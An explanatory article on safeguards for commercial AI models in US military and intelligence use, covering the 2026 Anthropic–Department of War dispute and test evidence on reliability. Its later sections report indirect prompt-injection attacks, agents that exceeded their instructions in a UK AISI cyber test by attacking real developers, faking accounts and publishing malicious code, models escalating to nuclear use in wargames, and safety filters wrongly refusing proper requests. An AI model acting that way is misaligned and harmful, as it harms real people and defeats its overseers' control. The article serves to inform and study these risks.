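# AI safety mechanisms in national security use: readiness, testing and gradual improvement

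## How commercial AI models came to run on classified networks

AI safety mechanisms in national security use are the measures that keep a commercial AI model within agreed limits when a military or intelligence agency uses it. Some are built into the model, which its developer has trained to decline certain requests. Others are outside it, such as smaller models that screen the traffic and block what the rules forbid, company engineers with security clearances, and contract terms that exclude particular uses. In the United States, these measures came into open dispute in February 2026, when the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) broke with the AI company Anthropic over two limits that Anthropic wanted to keep.

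The commercial products are built on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Each is a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to answer questions, summarise documents and write computer code. It can also work as an "agent", carrying out a task of many steps with little supervision. The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) uses "frontier" for the companies that lead the development of such models and study their benefits and risks. These companies built their models for the public and for business, but the same models can also do intelligence work, such as summarising intercepted messages.

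To be ready for a military use, a model must be good enough at the task, and its safeguards must be good enough to keep it to permitted tasks. A model that mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher in a photograph is not good enough at the task. If a model reads photographs perfectly but for a purpose its developer has ruled out, its safeguards have failed. Developers have raised both concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had at first stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

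### Unclassified, sensitive and secret systems

A classified network is a government computer network, cut off from the public internet, for information whose release would harm national security. The US government grades such information as confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much harm its release would do. A broad range of other material, such as personnel records, is unclassified but still not for the public, and the government calls it controlled unclassified information. The Department uses NIPRNet, which connects to the internet through guarded gateways, for unclassified work, and a separate network, SIPRNet, for work up to the secret grade.

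The Department sorts the commercial cloud services it rents by Impact Level, which depends on how sensitive the information is and how much damage would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. The *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), defines four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6.

| Impact Level | Information | Usual connection | Who shares the cloud |
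| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Public material, and other unclassified material whose disclosure would do limited harm | The internet | Any customer, including the public |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, for most military users | Government bodies and the contractors that support them |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet, for most military users | Federal agencies and their contractors, or the Department alone |
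| 6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet or other approved secure circuits | Federal or military users, on infrastructure separate from the provider's other services |

DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* places an ordinary public website at Level 2. The largest step is from Level 5 to Level 6, where the provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to classified work, although DISA expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product. A company therefore has to set up a second copy of its service, separate from the machines that serve the public, and its employees can inspect that copy only if they have a clearance and a connection to the classified network.

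The guide covers classification levels only up to secret. For higher levels, it refers readers to the intelligence agencies, which offer their own approved clouds. Officials still speak of an "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

All of these levels concern the protection of information. A Level 6 approval means that officials trust the cloud to protect secret information. It does not show that the model's answers are right or that the model will decline an improper request. Official announcements can blur this difference. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) gives Level 5 certification as the reason the tools are "secure for operational use". That is true of the data, but the certification does not establish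 whether the model is accurate or will decline improper requests.

### What the models do there

Most of the Department's users use these models on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform that the Department launched on 9 December 2025 for service members, civilian staff and contractors. It opened with a government version of Gemini, certified at Level 5. People use the platform mostly for office work. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's launch memo named writing documents and doing research. Versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform by the end of August 2026. The Department describes its version of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT Mil, as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's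 AI System Options*.

GenAI.mil has many users, but on average they seem to use it lightly. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a Department of War press release of 1 May 2026, reports over 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. That is about 15 to 75 prompts per user, or less than one per working day. The release also says the platform cut many tasks "from months to days", but gives no measurement to support this. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription, because GenAI.mil did not connect to other software or to an inbox and, for this user, could not build agents. The Department had been training sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July, so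 the platform's capabilities may vary by user.

The public record on classified work is much thinner. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude at the Department and other national security agencies. Part of that work ran through the Maven Smart System, a military data platform supplied by the software company Palantir. CDAO describes Maven as a platform for analysing and combining sensor data to detect objects in real time, and its 2025 announcement listed Maven among the systems with commercial generative models built in. In March 2026 US forces were using Anthropic's products in wartime operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

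The models' contribution to those operations is harder to establish. The Department describes the purpose of classified deployment in phrases such as to "augment warfighter decision-making", which could mean anything from improving a briefing to producing a list of targets. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was still asking Hegseth whether the Department used AI at any stage of target selection and, if so, how it checked the results.

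### The agreements and the break, 2025 to 2026

On 14 July 2025 CDAO announced prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with the stated aim of developing agents for a range of military tasks. The government may spend up to $200 million under each agreement, so each company may have received less.

Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to both Amodei and Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Axios reported in mid-February 2026 that the Department was using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in unclassified settings. A defence official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the competing models were "just behind" for specialised government applications. The Department therefore entered its dispute with Anthropic while relying on Claude for the work that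 was hardest to move to another model.

By then the Department had also committed itself to moving faster. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued three memoranda, one of which sent the Department's leaders a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the aim as an "AI-first" fighting force, built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects", wider access to the Department's data and more computing power. The strategy also set deadlines, including what Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* calls a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement".

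Anthropic and the Department split at the end of February over the terms of Anthropic's contract. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Department insisted on "any lawful use" of the model. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused the Department's terms. He said officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because officials would be treating the company as a danger and its product as indispensable.

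The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, about an hour before the Department's deadline for the company to give way. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced the supply-chain label shortly after the deadline and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He allowed six months to switch to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic received the formal notice the following week.

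Within hours of the announcement against Anthropic, OpenAI had its own agreement to put models on classified networks. The agreement allowed the models to be used for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI maintained that it had more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. On 2 March the company published an amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought on the open market. OpenAI added that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use its services. Scientific American describes the amendment as a hasty fix made after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came under heavy pressure inside and outside the company. OpenAI says it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible.

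xAI had also agreed to classified use in February, as Warren noted in her letter. On 1 May the Department announced a larger group: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services in the morning, and Oracle a few hours later. It called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", which stretches the term. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Department's research and engineering, divided them more usefully into companies with proprietary models, suppliers of open-source models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Reflection, a start-up with backing from Nvidia, had yet to release a model to the public when Warren wrote in July.

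The agreements cover Levels 6 and 7 and "lawful operational use", but little else about them is public. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts on 1 May while others were still settling the details. The Department gave no prices or dates for the models' arrival, and it was unclear how it would use the new tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). An announcement of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a given model was running on a given network. The ban on Anthropic also doesn't prove that its models were not being used, since Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities that the company had not yet released to the public.

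### The move off Anthropic's models

Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Hegseth had allowed. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition from the products in use in Iran. On 10 September, two weeks after the six months ran out, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said the work on Maven had moved months earlier and the rest would move by the end of September. Vincent reports the figure as Michael gave it, and Michael did not explain whether it counted systems, users or tasks. He had also led the Department's negotiations with Anthropic, and had reason to describe the change as painless. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September.

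Michael concluded from the episode that the Department had been wrong to rely on a single model, because the leading company can change from month to month. That point does not depend on who was right about the contract. He added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. His account seems to conflict with that of the official who in February had called the competitors "just behind", but seven months is a long time in this industry, and the two remarks could both have been accurate when made. Neither man offered test results. A Department with several suppliers has to judge each model and each set of safeguards separately, and Warren had asked in July what internal testing it does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for the same use.

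## Why developers say some uses are not ready

Some companies that supply these models have called certain military uses premature. Altman made the broadest such statement in a social media post in early March 2026, while defending OpenAI's hurried agreement with the Department. "There are many things the technology just isn't ready for," he wrote, according to Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026). He added that in many areas OpenAI did not yet understand "the trade-offs required for safety", and that it would work through these slowly with the Department, using technical safeguards and other methods. He did not list the uses or areas.

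OpenAI was more definite about why it had stayed out of classified work, saying "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". It had since worked to make sure that a classified deployment would respect its three red lines, the uses it will not allow whatever the customer asks: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The announcement includes no test results showing when or how the safeguards became ready. On the day it appeared, Altman conceded that the deal "was definitely rushed", as Kahn reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026).

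In his narrower statement of 26 February, Amodei wrote that frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons need proper guardrails, "which don't exist today". He left open their future use, writing that they "may prove critical" to national defence, and called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He made no such concession about mass domestic surveillance.

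Google has said less about readiness. When it extended Gemini to classified networks in late April, its spokesperson Jenn Crider spoke against using AI for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. It is unclear whether the oversight condition applies to both uses or only to weapons. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, came closer to a claim about readiness when he wrote in a memo to employees that current AI tools were not appropriate for these uses without human oversight, according to Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*. The Next Web noted a Bloomberg report, published on the day Google confirmed the deal, that the company had also dropped out of a drone-swarm programme. It is unclear whether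 doubts about readiness played a part in that decision.

xAI appears to have made no public statement about readiness for these uses. It accepted "all lawful purposes" before OpenAI did, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. Its silence does not show that it thinks Grok is ready for everything the law permits.

OpenAI restated its position in July with looser wording on weapons. The July principles are based on the company's "current understanding" of the technology, and it expects to change how it applies them in response to evidence. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but people need not decide on every action if they set the type of target, the area and the duration. A weapon that attacked several targets within those limits would be fully autonomous by the usual definition, and the February red line seemed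 to exclude such a weapon. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the two positions consistent, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gave the February wording as the company's rule in late November.

### Four claims behind "not ready"

People who call a use "not ready" may be making any of four claims, and often make several at once:

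- The model makes too many mistakes at the task.
- The safeguards that the use needs are missing, or nobody has tested them.
- Nobody yet understands how much usefulness a given degree of safety costs.
- The use is wrong, or the law on it is inadequate, even if the model works perfectly.

Amodei's claim about mistakes is the easiest to test. It would no longer hold if a complete weapon system, used by its real operators in realistic conditions, made serious errors no more often than trained troops doing the same task. The tests would have to cover bad weather, damaged sensors, crowded streets and an enemy who tries to deceive the system, because a good average can hide terrible results in rare conditions. His statement doesn't include an acceptable error rate, so it's unclear what result would satisfy him. He was also describing the models of February 2026, and a better model could make the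 claim obsolete even if nobody changed their view of autonomous weapons. Defense News still reported it as Anthropic's position in September.

The acceptable number of mistakes depends on the use. Michael later said on a podcast that he had put two scenarios to Anthropic during the negotiations. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. In the other, a laser defends sleeping soldiers against a swarm of drones. He argued that an autonomous counterattack on the missile would carry little risk "because it's in space", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He also said that the Department was developing procedures to allow different levels of autonomy according to the risk, and that Anthropic had offered exceptions for both scenarios. If his account is right, both sides accepted that a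 system unfit to choose among people in a city might still be fit to shoot at a missile, which is more agreement than their public statements suggest. It is unclear from either scenario why the job would need a large language model, since missile defences already use specialised software.

A reliable model can still lack safeguards. For a weapon, these would include ways for a commander to see what the system is doing, limit where and how long it operates, and stop it. For a model on a classified network, they would include a way to detect forbidden uses. The claim that safeguards are missing would be disproved if independent testers with access to the real deployment tried hard to get the model to do forbidden work and almost always failed, and if operators showed in exercises that they could stop a malfunctioning system in time.

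Anthropic's own safeguards against the two disputed uses were weak. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes the usage policy for the Department as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic cannot enforce it technically and does not directly see how the Department uses the model. Kahn reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told critics that usage policies alone "are not a guarantee of anything". She said OpenAI's layers of technical protection were stronger. Her colleague Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, called the additions to OpenAI's contract "window dressing". The Intercept (2026) summed up Altman's case to the public as "Trust me". Outsiders cannot settle the argument because OpenAI has published only parts of the agreement.

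Altman's remark about trade-offs is harder to interpret, but he may have meant the kind of problem that arises when a filter screens requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is improper, and the filter stops 95% of improper requests but also blocks 1% of proper ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 improper ones and 999 proper ones, or about ten wrong refusals for every right one. A looser filter would block fewer proper requests but let more improper ones through.

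A wrong refusal that would be a nuisance in office work could get people killed in a military operation, and this possibility alarmed the Department. After the January raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Michael wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next one, as Ma reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (2026). When the appeals court upheld Anthropic's blacklisting in September, its majority raised the same concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

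To show that the trade-offs are now understood, someone would have to measure how often the safeguards refuse proper requests and how often they allow improper ones, using the same realistic workload and several safeguard settings. Someone with authority would then have to make a non-technical decision about how many wrong refusals to accept for each improper request stopped. OpenAI has already taken a position on that decision, saying it will not remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

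### Why surveillance is a different kind of objection

The objection to mass domestic surveillance is mainly that the use is wrong and the law is out of date. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and combining them used to take a lot of labour. Powerful AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life, "automatically and at massive scale". A more accurate model would make the surveillance more effective, so better test scores could not resolve the objection.

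There is also a smaller technical concern. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told Michael in their emails that using Claude for this purpose could result in "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Better testing and tighter controls could deal with that.

The complaint about the law would no longer hold if Congress required a warrant for purchased data, limited how agencies may combine it, and gave a court or an inspector the means to check compliance. Amodei also called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", which is a value judgement that no law or experiment would refute.

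OpenAI reports that the Department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. Michael likewise told Pirate Wires (2026), "that's not our business". The disagreement was over what counts as surveillance. Michael complained on the podcast that Anthropic did not want the Department to "bulk-collect public information on people" with its system, and he protested to Pirate Wires that AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet themselves. He has a point about consistency, but a company that trains a model on web pages has no power to arrest people, and Amodei was worried about a government that holds a profile of every citizen.

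The companies also object to autonomous weapons because of their values, so making the systems more reliable would remove only some of their objections. In a memo to staff in February, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" that AI should not be used for autonomous lethal weapons, and gave no reason related to reliability. OpenAI's red line on automated decisions is partly about accountability, which even a perfectly accurate system would not provide. Anthropic told the court that giving up its usage limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

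### Whether a developer should be the judge

The Department responds that the government decides how to use what it buys, within the law. Michael argued during the talks that the government should have the final say over individual technology firms, a person familiar with the discussions told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold or condition critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

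The companies concede much of this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". Altman said he was terrified of a world where AI companies act as if they have more power than the government. By July OpenAI was supporting legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and said its role was to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

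A use can be lawful even if the product is not fit for it, and "all lawful purposes" covers only lawfulness. A government lawyer can find a weapon lawful without knowing how its model behaves when a sensor fails. The developer knows more about the model's behaviour but less about the mission. Amodei made this argument in an email to Michael on 15 January, writing that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, told Nolan for *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (2026) that it would set "a very dangerous precedent" to coerce a company into allowing life-and-death uses that it considers unreliable.

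A supplier that refuses to sell for one purpose can't normally veto that use, because the customer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another supplier. In February, however, no other frontier model was running on the classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal partly worked as a veto. Competitors have since arrived, which makes the refusal less of a veto but also less of a safeguard, since another company may accept the work.

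The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic wanted a larger role. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting to call them each time he needed an exception, even with missiles on the way. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, and Anthropic has called Michael's version "patently false". If Michael is right, Anthropic was asking for the operational role that Amodei disclaims. Lin found no evidence in the record that the company sought control over operations beyond its usage policies.

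Michael also doubts that Anthropic meant what it said. He told Pirate Wires that weapons and surveillance were "red herrings" that Anthropic leaked to the press to attract OpenAI's researchers and consumers who dislike Trump. Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling". Anthropic did gain some customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store after the break. But the company also says that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, which makes publicity an unlikely motive. Its policy for the Department had always excluded both uses, and Amodei argued from reliability in private emails as well as in public. The charge that "not ready" hides a policy preference is stronger, because Anthropic also appealed to its values, so reliability was never its only reason, and Amodei openly stated the preference on surveillance.

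Another reply is that a company that refuses a use will never learn how to make it safe. OpenAI comes close to this view. Altman described the changes to its agreement as part of "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system in stages and correcting it from experience. Under the July principles, work with governments should help identify uses for which AI is not yet ready. The argument is sound for office work and much analysis, where people can catch errors and report them. It is weaker for weapons, because the first errors may kill people and developers can learn many of the same lessons from simulations and exercises. Learning also depends on information reaching the developer. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, so it learns from classified use of Claude only what officials choose to pass on.

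Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work directly with the Department on research to make AI more reliable for autonomous weapons, and that the Department had not accepted. Officials do not seem to have publicly described the offer or given a reason for declining it. Michael came closest on the podcast a week later, when he said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" who would "work with me on autonomous" and was "not going to wig out in the middle". That sounds much like what Anthropic says it was offering. Perhaps Michael wanted the research without the usage limits, and Anthropic meant to keep the limits until the research had succeeded, but neither has said so.

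## What tests show about reliability

A full test of Amodei's claim about mistakes would have the real operators use a complete weapon system. The public evidence mostly covers commercial models answering questions or carrying out tasks in a laboratory, without the documents, tools and instructions they would have in a classified deployment. It does include failures that would matter in such a deployment, including giving inconsistent answers, obeying text planted by an adversary, exceeding orders when acting as agents, and escalating readily.

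### Easy questions, asked many times

Most published scores give the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. A model can score well and still answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three variants with different names, order or layout. The researchers, who work at Google, put each question to 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, so one wrong answer in sixteen counts as a failure.

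The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. On the stricter sixteen-answer measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between the two measures widens quickly further down the list. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points behind on the sixteen-answer measure, although refusals of harmless questions explain about four of the 29. On average, half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. The occasional errors are a bigger problem for a buyer, because a model can pass an acceptance test on such a question and then fail on it in use.

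Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The models mostly misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. Extra reasoning helped little with vision. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only three on vision tasks. Imagery analysts routinely count half-hidden vehicles in photographs, so this is an unfortunate weakness in a military model. But Maven has specialised computer vision to find objects, and a language model connected to it may only have to read the resulting list.

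These percentages are not error rates for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and they gave the models no tools. A deployed model could use counting software and would receive many questions that no model gets wrong. It would also have to process abbreviations, sensor formats and half-legible reports that are probably rare in its training data. Without results on classified material, outsiders cannot tell whether its error rate would be higher or lower than these percentages.

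The models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74% on the strict measure, up from 50% for Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92%, up from 83% for GPT-6 Astra. All four came out after Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in late July 2026.

### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that prepares an intelligence summary might take fifty steps to find reports, translate them, extract names and dates, and match these with other records. If each step is correct with probability *p*, and errors occur independently, all *n* steps are correct with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the agent completes all fifty steps without error about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to about 95%.

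The results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that it is fair to treat one model's failures on separate questions as independent, even when the questions are similar. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly in all four attempts. If its failures were independent across questions, it would do this for every question in a family of four 77% of the time. It actually did so 80.5% of the time.

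The steps of a real task are less independent of each other. An agent that misreads the date of a report at step three may get a dozen later steps wrong as a result. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more chains without errors, but the faulty chains contain more of them. An agent may also notice an inconsistency and go back to correct it, which the formula does not include. For both reasons, 61% is probably too pessimistic.

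With several suppliers, the Department could have one model check another's work, but different models tend to fail on the same inputs, which weakens the check. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few failed the other three questions. If two models were each wrong 1% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 1 of 10,000 cases. When models tend to fail on the same inputs, both are wrong more often than that.

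Regular human review can make an agent more reliable on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 99% of the time, and a reviewer checks the work after every ten steps. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten faulty stretches and has the agent redo them, the chance of a clean result rises from 61% to about 95%. If the reviewer catches only half of them, it rises to about 77%. Review helps only while a fault can be reversed. If the agent deletes a file or sends an order at step seven, the reviewer won't see it until after step ten.

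### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. An attacker can hide a command in a web page, an email or a file, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, is most dangerous with agents because they can act on the command.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lower rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success against the most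 resistant model, and eight against the least resistant.

The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) reports a much higher average, with 19.6% of attacked runs compromised when a model judged the results and 15.4% under a simpler automatic check. But the models tested include small and old ones, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so the average is a poor guide to how a frontier model would behave.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both date from 2025, and their successors may well be harder to fool. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, one of the companies in the Department's May agreements, describes a recurring competition that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government testing institutes and the major developers. In the competition, which ran as recently as August 2026, contestants try to make agents take harmful, irreversible actions, such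 as leaking private data or making payments.

Outsiders cannot type to a model on a classified network, but text they wrote can still reach it, because intelligence agencies collect adversaries' documents. An adversary who expects a model to read his intercepted email can put instructions in it. Unlike a contestant, he cannot watch the result and adjust, but he can rehearse on the commercial version, and the competition produced attack strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and across several families of models. The network's isolation makes theft harder, because an agent with no route to the internet cannot send anything there, but a planted instruction could still make the model leave a name out of a summary.

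### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An agent can also act outside its assigned task with no attacker involved. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was testing how well models could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5, with its usual cyber safeguards off, took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

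In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. The institute's security team discovered the problem after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also misbehaved.

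To find out why, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

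Both companies had already disclosed incidents of their own, OpenAI on 21 July and Anthropic on 30 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic later found a fourth case and published a longer assessment. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises where the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

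Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack. That is reassuring for paperwork on GenAI.mil but less so for cyber operations, which Amodei listed among the national security uses of Claude, because there the model would be told to attack. Armed forces also run exercises that look like real operations, so a model that too readily concludes it is in an exercise would be particularly dangerous to them. However, military orders usually limit what troops may attack. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents gave the model a target machine but did not define which systems were in scope, and the behaviour of Opus 4.7 suggests that a clear limit helps.

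In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The company has given METR, which evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate the four incidents independently.

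### Escalation in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how models behave in simulated international crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models act for invented countries in a wargame. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases the game ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results for 12 later models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands. The models in both experiments are now obsolete.

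The best-known successor is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other as leaders of two nuclear powers. Both sides could bluff, because on each turn they announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic strike, according to King's College London. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that were concessions.

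Time pressure seemed to change behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular scenarios they came with. But the 320 simpler conflict games in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) showed a similar pattern. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war, and when the models knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game did. When the models could communicate, 42.5% of games ended in war.

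Some of Payne's more alarming results came largely from the rules of his game. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases it had chosen something less extreme, and the simulation replaced that choice with all-out war to represent an accident. The title of one online reply, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, refers to this. Gemini often wrote that its unpredictability was a strategic tool, but Payne's instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. The 21 games are also too few to show how often a rare event would happen.

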